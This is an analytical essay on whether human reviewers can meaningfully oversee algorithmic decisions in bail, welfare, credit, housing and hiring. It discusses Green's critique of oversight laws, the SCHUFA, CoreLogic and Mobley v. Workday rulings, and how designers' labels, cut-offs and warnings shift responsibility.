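Suppose a benefits system flags a family for fraud and shows the file to a caseworker, who can click "agree" or "disagree". Even if she understands the alert, checks the bank statements, finds an error and clicks "disagree", the file goes into a queue that nobody reads, and the family's payments stop at midnight anyway.

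This arrangement also fails to make the right person answerable. The file names a caseworker as the reviewer, so a family that complains will probably hear that she approved the decision or failed to stop it. She could be responsible for clicking "agree" without looking, or for keeping quiet after she learned where the files went. But she isn't responsible for the lost payments, because nothing on her screen could have prevented them. If there had been no reviewer, the family would at least have asked who set up the system.

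An option can be real even if it is unattractive. Sterz and colleagues mention one such option, a button that would stop an entire production line. In Allegheny County, child welfare screeners needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. This made disagreeing more trouble, but screeners still did it, and their decisions changed what happened to families. If supervisors had refused every request, the same rule would have given screeners a pseudo-choice. An inspector could not tell these two situations apart by reading the county's policy and would have to check how past requests were decided.

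Having fewer options can improve people's decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%. A person then picks from the set, unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. In certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the proposed set.

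But up to 5% of the sets may leave out the correct answer, and in those cases the person can't correct the error, however much she knows. It would be unfair to hold her accountable for those errors. The people who chose 95% and decided that she couldn't go outside the set had control over those errors and should explain them. A hospital might reasonably accept this restriction to reduce mistakes overall, as long as it didn't then describe her as the person who made every decision.

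### Whether people can do the job

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that lawmakers rely on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasised that humans must keep their discretion. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the term precisely.

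Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. They also don't affect most of the tools that cause public controversy, since a human already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare.

The problem with discretion is that people often use it badly. As the evidence on overrides showed, many judges make worse decisions when they depart from a tool, although some make better ones. Green adds that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

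The documents that ask for "meaningful" oversight suggest that overseers should understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green doubts that the usual ways of helping them do this are effective. In the experiments he cites, explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect its errors. People still showed automation bias after training. In simulated cases, risk scores also led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations without realising it. A judge affected in this way could interpret the score correctly and explain her decision honestly, but still not know how much the score had changed that decision.

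The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested oversight with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own biases still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

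These results suggest that the professionals' intentions were part of the problem. Teaching them to detect discrimination might do little good if they believe their employer wants them to pick the most profitable applicant. In the experiment, replacing the biased system also reduced discrimination more than having a professional review its advice.

### How oversight can excuse everyone else

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. Officials who believe a human will catch the errors have less reason to ask whether the tool is good enough to use, and they can blame that human when something goes wrong. Vendors and agencies can take credit for an algorithm that is supposedly better than people, and also defend it by saying people check it. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide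 what support job seekers get. When the public became concerned, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

Green's main example of misplaced blame is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use such a system, were more responsible for the arrest than the officers.

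The officers may still have deserved their punishment. A detective who knows that a match is usually wrong has more reason to check it, and blaming him does not reduce the chief's responsibility. Green objects that the inquiry stopped with the detective and his commander. Disciplining them did not address the decision to give detectives a tool that was wrong 96% of the time.

Courts have also justified the use of risk scores by pointing to judges' discretion. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed the scores in sentencing and trusted trial judges to give them "proper consideration and appropriate weight". In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court held that a judge could use the score to inform a sentence but not to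 determine it, and that the score must come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

Green thinks this reasoning is circular. If risk scores improve sentencing, they must change some sentences. If a judge may use a score only when she would have passed the same sentence without it, there is no point in giving it to her. The list of concerns doesn't help much, because she learns from it that the score may be wrong but not when.

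The Wisconsin court has a partial defence. It can find that the score made no difference to one defendant's sentence without holding that scores should never make a difference. A score could also influence part of a sentence without determining all of it. But this defence relies on judges knowing how much a score influenced them, and the experiments on risk scores suggest that they often don't. If an appeal court asks the trial judge how much the score mattered, the judge may therefore answer sincerely but incorrectly.

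### Justifying a tool before its use

Green wants to keep humans involved rather than let algorithms decide alone, and he proposes that government agencies justify a tool before they use it for important decisions. An agency would first write a report on whether an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much the decision requires individual judgment and how far rigorous, open testing has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy.

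| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency would have to monitor the professionals' decisions. Its report would also need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology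 and get the city council's approval before using it.

Under these rules, a county would have difficulty adopting the Public Safety Assessment. Bail usually requires a judge to weigh liberty against risk, so the county would need evidence that judges decide better with the tool, and the Dane County trial found that they made no fewer mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, and most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The decision there seems to need little discretion and the algorithm seems fairly trustworthy, so the table could favor letting the algorithm decide. Green would probably not welcome that conclusion, and could reply that someone must still judge how much risk justifies jailing a person, or that pretrial risk scores are unjust however accurate they are.

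Public review can also go wrong. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission responded to years of public criticism by removing so much from its risk tool that judges found it useless. But the commission believed the law required it to produce a tool, whereas Green's process would allow a public body to refuse one. His proposal would also make it clearer who is accountable for a harmful tool. The agency's leaders would have signed a document saying that the tool was suitable and that staff could oversee it, so they could not easily blame only a careless employee later.

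### Why reviewers may still be worth keeping

Green argues, in part, that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask the same people to check them. But an overseer only has to recognise some of the cases in which the system is wrong, even if it predicts better than she does overall.

Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a judge working alone would be right in only 70. She overrides the tool in 5 cases because she has decisive information that it lacks, such as that the file includes another man's convictions by mistake. The tool was wrong in 4 of those 5, so she gains 4 correct decisions and loses 1. Together they are right in 83 cases, more than either would be alone. Now suppose she also overrides the tool in 25 other cases on a hunch, and it was right in 20 of them. She gains 5 correct decisions and loses 20, and the total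 drops to 68.

When a decision has two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the tool helps on average only in a group of cases where the tool is wrong more than half the time. You can't tell from the number of overrides whether they meet this condition. Yet according to some official guidance that Green cites, including from the UK's data protection regulator, a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. An agency that turned this warning into a target could push the judge in the example from 5 overrides towards 30.

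Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think it would be a mistake to give up on oversight, since people have caught system errors in practice, as Allegheny County's screeners seem to have done. They also describe changes that might help. One is to include examples of the system's errors in training, so that overseers learn to recognise them. Another is to make overseers think about the case before they see the output. In the bail example, the judge would hear from the lawyers and the man's employer, write down whether she would release him, and only then see the words "high risk". If she changed her mind, a reviewing court could see her first decision and ask her why. Users tend to like a system less when it forces them to think first, but this seems to reduce the system's influence on their judgment.

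## Whose decision it is in law

A judge who misreads a risk score works for the court that issues the order, so it is clear whose decision it was. This is less clear in lending, housing and hiring, where one company often produces the output and another acts on it. The customer can say it only trusted the vendor, which can reply that it only supplied information.

Three courts have dealt with arguments like these, each using a different test. The EU's Court of Justice asked how heavily the customer relied on the output, a US appeals court asked whether the vendor directly caused the harm, and a federal trial court in California asked whether the customer had handed part of its own job to the vendor. The rulings don't strictly conflict, because the courts were applying different laws. But a customer's misreading of an output can bring the vendor within the law under the European test and help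 the vendor escape liability under the appeals court's test.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

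The Court of Justice interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that compares people with others who have similar characteristics to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

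The Court held that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It treated the processing as solely automated because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling. The score also affected applicants significantly if lenders drew "strongly" on it, and the referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

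The Court looked for automation only in SCHUFA's calculation, even though a bank employee took part before the bank refused the loan. It used the bank's behaviour to measure how much that calculation affected the applicant. Having an employee sign every refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If scoring were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so it would not have to give applicants the explanation that the GDPR requires for such decisions. The lender might have to give an explanation but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

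The ruling meant that the law prohibited SCHUFA's scoring unless one of the exceptions applied. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The ruling did not make SCHUFA liable for the lost loan.

### When contracts forbid relying on the score

A credit agency could object that its contracts forbid lenders to refuse anyone on the score alone. A lender who does so anyway gives the score more weight than the agency intended, and the agency may not know. It seems odd that the agency's legal duties should depend on how its customers use the score. If one bank refuses everyone with a low score and another invites them to an interview, the same score could count as a decision only when the agency sends it to the first bank.

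The objection is partly persuasive as a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't refute the Court's reasoning, which depends on what lenders do. A contract clause protects an applicant only if the loan officer follows it. If a clause were enough to take the score outside Article 22, every agency would write one, and people like OQ would be no better off.

Establishing what lenders actually do is harder. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may have followed the score blindly, or they may have checked each applicant's income and savings and found that people with low scores usually had little of either. One could tell the difference by looking at the applicants whose other evidence was good. If 20 of the 1,000 had large savings and the bank refused 19 of them, the officers were probably following the score. If it refused only 5, they were using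 their own judgement. The Court did not set out such a test, or say how often lenders must follow a score before they draw "strongly" on it.

### What an applicant can learn about a score

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two fewer changes of address. If the agency claims that this would reveal trade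 secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This kind of explanation covers how the agency reached its result but not how the phone company interpreted it. Suppose the agency gives an applicant a B, the second-best of its six grades, and a clerk at the phone company takes B to mean a doubtful customer. Even if the agency fully explains the B, the applicant will not know why it led the company to refuse her a contract unless the company tells her what it thought a B meant.

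The EU may soon change Article 22. The European Commission has proposed amending the EU's digital laws, in a package separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's oversight duties. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The member states seem more cautious. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where their governments negotiate, proposed a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

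The compromise would still widen the exception for contracts by letting a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender, for example, could use the exception even if its staff could assess applications by hand. The change was still only a proposal in late May 2026, when the presidency circulated a further revision in *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the European Union, 2026). Two committees in the European Parliament share responsibility for the proposal.

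### A rental application in Connecticut

In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a landlord's use of a criminal record check. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo, a tenant in Windham, Connecticut, asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident the year before. WinnResidential, which managed the building, first had to approve Mikhail as a tenant. It checked his record with CrimSAFE, a program from the screening company CoreLogic that searches criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions.

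The landlord chooses which types of offence CrimSAFE looks for, their severity and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The landlord also chooses the message that accompanies a result and which employees can see the details. By default, every new user gets the full report. WinnResidential had restricted the full report to senior managers because executives worried that on-site staff would think of their leasing commissions when deciding whom to accept.

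CrimSAFE's reports include a "lease decision" based on the landlord's criteria and the applicant's credit score and criminal history. The staff at Arroyo's building were told only "Record(s) Found", with a note to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and then follow the building's own screening policies. The leasing agent couldn't see the records to verify them, and told Arroyo that her son's application had failed.

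Arroyo needed months to find out why. CoreLogic would not give her Mikhail's file without a power of attorney, which he was not capable of granting. It later agreed to accept a court certificate showing that she was his conservator, but rejected her copy because it had no visible seal. In December 2016 WinnResidential told her that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She contacted the court there, and by April 2017 the charge was gone. She had meanwhile complained to a state human rights commission, which held a hearing that June. Ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, about fourteen months after rejecting him.

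In its answer to her complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the criminal record findings, because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic had told the landlord to apply its own policies. The leasing agent had in effect treated a finding that needed checking as a final decision, though WinnResidential's settings left the agent little chance to do anything except ask a manager.

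### Why CoreLogic did not cause the refusal

Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act. She argued that rejecting people for their criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants, meaning it harms them disproportionately whether or not anyone intends it. The trial court ruled that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord, not CoreLogic, made housing unavailable.

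The Second Circuit disagreed. The Act makes it unlawful to make housing "unavailable" to people for prohibited reasons and exempts no class of defendant. Courts had already accepted that banks, towns and real estate agents could be liable, so a screening company isn't exempt just because it isn't a landlord.

CoreLogic won on causation instead. Arroyo had to prove proximate cause, meaning that the harm was closely enough connected to what the defendant did. The Fair Housing Act requires a direct connection, not just foreseeable harm, and liability stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. The refusal came several steps after CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, because WinnResidential still had to choose the settings, decide who would see the report, decide whether to investigate, and accept or reject the applicant.

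Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could have left old records and mere charges out of its results. The court replied that federal law lets CoreLogic report charges less than seven years old, and that making such information available doesn't violate the Fair Housing Act.

Her last argument came from employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, a vice president fired an employee because she believed a biased supervisor's false complaints about him. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias even though someone else had made the final decision. The Second Circuit said that this "cat's paw" theory applies when one person manipulates another into acting as a "mere conduit". The theory did not fit WinnResidential, because it had received accurate information that it had asked for, and any discriminatory policy was its own.

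The court's answer is convincing about the policy but less so about the individual decision. WinnResidential chose to search for pending charges, so the policy didn't come from CoreLogic. But it's hard to identify anyone who exercised judgement about Mikhail before the refusal. The agent couldn't see the charge, and the company later pleaded that it didn't know the facts. The court treated CoreLogic as not responsible for the refusal because WinnResidential had the power to look further, whether or not anyone used it. The Court of Justice would have asked how often landlords rejected people after seeing "Record(s) Found".

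The Second Circuit also quoted the trial judge's view that no landlord using CrimSAFE could reasonably think CoreLogic made its decisions. That view is harder to accept when the report contains a "lease decision". The managers who chose the settings would have known whose rules produced it, but an agent who saw only the result had less reason to know.

Other plaintiffs could still succeed after this ruling. An appeals court accepts a trial judge's findings about causation unless they are clearly wrong, and these findings came from a ten-day trial about one program. A vendor that set its own cut-offs or supplied false records would have a weaker defence. Arroyo, however, got nothing from CoreLogic, because the Second Circuit reversed the trial court's award of $1,000 plus punitive damages over Mikhail's file on the ground that she had never provided a valid certificate. She had already settled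 with WinnResidential, so no court decided whether the landlord broke the law.

The ruling may also encourage vendors to take steps that protect them more than applicants. CoreLogic's many settings helped its defence, and so did its note asking the reader to verify the records, even though the person who rejected Mikhail could not have followed that note without a manager's help.

### Workday as an employer's agent

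Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications, but he did not sue any of the employers. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 without getting one. He applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

US laws against hiring discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. At that stage of the case, she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, including his claim that Workday's software recommended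 some candidates and rejected others instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

She contrasted this with ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

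CoreLogic's CrimSAFE falls somewhere between the spreadsheet and Workday's alleged system. It sorted criminal records into categories and produced a "lease decision", but it searched by criteria the landlord had set. Mobley alleges that Workday's own algorithms helped to supply the criteria, so the two American courts may disagree less than it seems.

Workday argued that these laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Lin asked its lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable for it. Judge Lin's concern about who could be sued resembles the Court of Justice's concern about who had to explain a score.

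An employer can't avoid its duties by delegating them, so it keeps them even when a court treats the vendor as its agent. A plaintiff suing the vendor must still prove that the vendor discriminated. Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

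*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an Employee Relations Law Journal article with the same name as the case, points out that the rejection may have been fast because the software was only applying an employer's own minimum requirements, such as a particular licence. If so, Workday would look much more like the maker of the spreadsheet.

### The case against Workday so far

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" for this preliminary step. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) reports Workday's disclosure that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the case could still become very large.

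In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed. Judge Lin disagreed, and on July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, she had also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Workday had argued that, as an agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that the state's law makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The vendor's liability is therefore separate from the employer's. This fits the view that one party's responsibility doesn't shrink because another is also responsible.

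Workday says the claims are false, according to The American Bazaar. No court has yet decided whether its software discriminated against anyone, or whether it did the work that Mobley says employers delegated to it. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. At that stage, the judge will look at evidence instead of allegations.

### Recommendations that recruiters can reject

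Judge Lin's test is easiest to apply when software rejects applicants by itself. In July 2025 she added features of HiredScore, a company that Workday had acquired, to the collective action. HiredScore recommends candidates for recruiters to review. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters rubber-stamp its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. He would judge this by what recruiters do in practice, even if they are formally free to disagree.

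This would bring the American test close to the European one, but it fits awkwardly with the idea of delegation, because an agent normally acts for someone who has agreed to it. Suppose an employer tells its recruiters to read every application, and one of them ignores this and rejects everyone with a low score. She has let the software decide without her employer's agreement. If her managers see the figures and do nothing for a year, it becomes easier to say that they have accepted the arrangement.

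An agent is also supposed to be under the control of the person it acts for, but employers can't inspect how Workday's models work. Chang replies that an employer needs only the *right* to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual recommendations. This is a reasonable answer for large employers, but a small firm may have the same rights without having anyone who knows how to audit a model.

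Chang compares Workday with OpenAI, which won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and received false statements about a man, but recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false. In Chang's view the journalist remained the decision-maker, because he had chosen the prompt and judged the answer. The comparison is loose, since defamation doesn't depend on who an employer's agent is. But the case does show that a user's correct reading of an output can help the company that produced it.

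In January 2026, other job applicants sued Eightfold, which also recommends candidates to recruiters, under laws on credit and background reports. Those laws regulate the company that compiles a report, so the applicants may not have to prove that Eightfold took over the employer's decision.

### One applicant under three tests

Suppose a warehouse company uses a vendor's program to sort job applications. The vendor designed the model, and the company can't change it. If the program has too little information to rank someone, it displays "manual review", and under its guide, recruiters should then read the application. Older applicants get this label more often because the program handles long careers badly. Helen, who is 58, gets the label, and a recruiter rejects her.

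In the first version, the recruiter reads Helen's application and rejects her because she lacks the forklift licence the job requires. In the second, he thinks the label "manual review" is a polite no, so he rejects nearly everyone who gets it without opening their applications. In the third, the vendor has set the label to "do not advance" instead, and he follows it as the vendor intended, again without opening any applications.

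The laws behind the three rulings would not all apply to the same employer, and the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover hiring. The table therefore shows how each court would probably treat the vendor if the court's reasoning did apply. The warehouse company remains responsible for its own part under all three rulings.

| What the recruiter does | Actual reliance (SCHUFA) | Direct causation (CoreLogic) | Delegated function (Mobley) |
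|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the application and rejects Helen over the licence | The label is not the decision | The vendor did not cause the rejection | The vendor is probably not an agent |
| Misreads "manual review" as a rejection | The label is probably the decision | The vendor probably did not cause the rejection | Unclear; it depends on whether the company accepted the practice |
| Follows "do not advance" | The label is the decision | The vendor may have caused the rejection | The vendor is probably an agent |

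The recruiter's misreading matters most in the second version, where it brings the vendor within the scope of the European test. If recruiters reject 195 of the 200 people labelled "manual review", the label determines what happens to them, even though the vendor meant it to do the opposite. The Court of Justice did not consider lenders who misunderstood a score, so the vendor could argue that the recruiter relied on his own invention rather than the vendor's output. But the Court wanted to protect people from the effects of automated scoring, and the effect on Helen is the same either way.

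Under the Second Circuit's test, the recruiter's misreading helps the vendor. The vendor told recruiters to read the application, just as CoreLogic told landlords to verify the records, and the recruiter's mistake came between the label and the rejection. In the third version, the vendor's model chose whom to reject and the recruiter added nothing, so he looks much more like a "mere conduit". The vendor could still argue that he was free to disagree, and the court gave that kind of freedom a lot of weight.

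The delegation test depends on what his employer knew. A company that bought the program to help recruiters find applications worth reading didn't ask the vendor to reject anyone. If its managers learned that recruiters were discarding every application marked "manual review" and liked the time it saved, Helen could argue that they had delegated the rejections to the program. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to reject people on the company's behalf, and its guide would be good evidence of that.

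It would also matter whether other recruiters made the same mistake. If fifty colleagues read the label correctly, the company doesn't draw strongly on it and hasn't delegated anything, although Helen still lost the job because of the label. The Court of Justice based its reasoning on what banks did in almost all cases, so that reasoning would be hard to apply to a single recruiter's misreading.

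The first consequences of the European result are fairly mild, though it may seem harsh on a vendor that wrote a clear guide. If the label is a decision, the vendor needs a legal basis for producing it and must be able to explain it, and Helen may be entitled to have a person consider her case. None of this requires blaming the vendor. A court deciding whether the vendor should compensate her for a lost job would have more reason to ask who made the mistake.

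### Blaming the AI itself

In California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars that argument when someone claims that an AI system harmed them and sues a defendant who developed, modified or used it.

The law leaves open the usual disputes between vendors and users, because defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault. If Helen sued in California, neither company could defend itself by saying that the program had acted on its own. But the vendor could argue that the recruiter ignored its guide, and the warehouse company could argue that the label was easy to misunderstand.

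## How product design moves responsibility

A vendor that labels a job application "manual review" can expect some recruiters to take the label for a polite rejection. Fewer would probably do so if the label said "No ranking: please read this application". The recruiter who discards Helen's application unread is responsible for doing that, but the vendor chose the words he misread and could have tried them out on a few recruiters first. The argument that designers share responsibility for such mistakes runs as follows:

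1. Designers choose how an output looks, including its wording, its cut-offs and how much detail comes with it.
2. Their choice changes, in predictable ways, how people read the output.
3. Designers can find out how people will read it before anyone comes to harm.
4. Someone who could have foreseen a harmful misreading, and could have made it less likely at a reasonable cost, shares responsibility for its results.
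5. So designers share responsibility for the foreseeable misreadings that they could have made less likely.

The usual conditions for moral responsibility are control and knowledge. The first two premises imply that designers have control, and the third implies that they have knowledge. A "designer" here is whoever decides what the user sees. That is often the developer, but in the bail example the county added "detention recommended", and WinnResidential decided that its leasing agents would not see criminal records.

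The third premise requires little of a designer. McPhee and colleagues learned that "high risk" could mean anything from 0% to 90% just by asking judges and probation staff. A developer could do the same before selling its product. It might still miss some misreadings, such as that of the judge who had moved from a county where Level 5 was the lowest risk, but under this argument it isn't responsible for mistakes that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

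### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the user's free choice comes between the design and the harm. The developer only wrote "high risk", and a judge who could have released the defendant chose to jail him. Similar reasoning helped CoreLogic in the Second Circuit.

How much a user's free choice excuses the designer depends on what the user chose. Dunn, the radiologist, knew that her software had displayed "possible cancer" and wrote "confirmed" anyway, so the display did not contribute to her lie. The bail judge chose to jail a man she believed was dangerous, but she did not choose to be wrong about him, and the label contributed to her mistake. A free choice does little to excuse a designer who contributed to the false belief behind it. The judge may also be fully responsible for her carelessness without the developer being any less responsible for the label.

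No design limits people to one interpretation of a product's output. Klenk uses the term "affordance" for what a design encourages. For example, the shape of a chair makes sitting natural, but nobody has to sit. Similarly, a conversational interface makes it natural to treat a program's answer as somebody's opinion.

A developer's design choices can change how often people make a mistake without controlling what any one of them thinks. Suppose 30 of every 100 judges would take "high risk" to mean "violent", and only 5 would make that mistake if the report said "35% chance of rearrest for any offence". Most judges would read the label correctly, but choosing it would cause 25 extra misreadings per 100 judges. Nobody can tell whether a particular judge who misread the label is one of those 25 or one of the 5 who would have been wrong anyway. The case for holding the developer responsible is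 therefore stronger for the extra misreadings overall than for any one defendant's detention.

A designer may also say that a warning hands the risk to the user, and some warnings do. The caution on Trevis Williams's report named the mistake and reached the detectives before they could make it. A line saying that a system can make mistakes is much less useful. If it appears under every answer, right or wrong, it gives the user no information about the answer in front of her:

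*P*(wrong | warning) = *P*(wrong)

A general warning may remind the user that errors happen, but she can't check everything and doesn't know where to start. A warning shifts responsibility to her only as far as it gives her knowledge she can use.

### Cut-offs, labels and numbers

The man in the bail example had a 35% chance of rearrest, and the developer had set the cut-off for "high risk" at 30%. Suppose the developer had chosen 40% instead, so that the report labeled him "moderate risk", and county policy paired that label with release and a monthly check-in. Or suppose the report had given only the number, with no label or recommendation.

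| | Cut-off at 30% | Cut-off at 40% | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | "High risk", "detention recommended" | "Moderate risk", "release recommended" | "35% chance of rearrest before trial, for any offence" |
| A likely misreading | He is violent | He will probably cause no trouble at all | The 35% is a fact about him rather than about people with his record |
| Who decides whether 35% is a high risk | The developer | The developer | The judge |

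The man's record and the prediction are the same in all three versions. Raising the cut-off may help him, but it doesn't make the report clearer, since "moderate" hides the 35% just as "high" did. It also affects many people at once, which gives the developer more control than any single judge has. If 120 of the county's 1,000 defendants have risks between 30% and 40%, the developer removes the word "high" from 120 reports without anyone learning anything new about those defendants.

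If the tool shows only the number, the judge knows more and has to make the value judgement herself. She is more responsible for the result, so she can't say afterwards that the tool called the man high-risk. She also gets no recommendation. In Albright's study, the recommendation affected Kentucky's judges even when they already knew the risk level.

A number needs an explanation too. Brandt mistook a score of 80 for an 80% chance of cancer. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports how people responded to a proposed AI tool for assessing wildfire risk to properties in Los Angeles County. About 53% wanted to see their risk as a colour band, 27% as a number and 20% as a descriptive label. Participants also asked what "72/100 High Risk" meant, even though it contains both a number and a label. The format people preferred may not be the one they would understand best.

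A child protection tool pictured in *Better Together?* (2025) handles this better by showing, beside the risk score, a chart of how often children with each score went into foster care within two years. A similar chart would have prevented Brandt's mistake. But the screen also emphasises the highest score of any child in the report. In the example, three children score 16, 15 and 17, and the screen shows a large 17, which a hurried worker could easily apply to all three.

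Designers must also decide whether to present a probability as good or bad news. A 35% chance of rearrest is a 65% chance of staying arrest-free, and Calaveras County's table uses the second form. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested how this choice affects the advice of language models. The models often changed their recommendation when the same odds appeared as a loss instead of a gain, but 98.1% of the 2,153 changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no. The wording shifted the models' ratings of risk about five times as much when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. People who rated the advice found it more directive when the odds appeared as a loss.

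That experiment tested models rather than judges or doctors, so it is only indirect evidence about how people read a score. It applies more directly when the user gets the score through a chatbot. If a clerk pastes "35% chance of rearrest" into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the judge may get firmer advice than if the clerk had pasted "65% chance of staying arrest-free".

### Detail that a user can check

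A designer who withholds detail can leave a user with the authority to make a decision but without the information it requires. WinnResidential's agent, for example, saw only "Record(s) Found". If a company has a good reason to hide records from its agents, it needs to give the decision to someone who can see the records.

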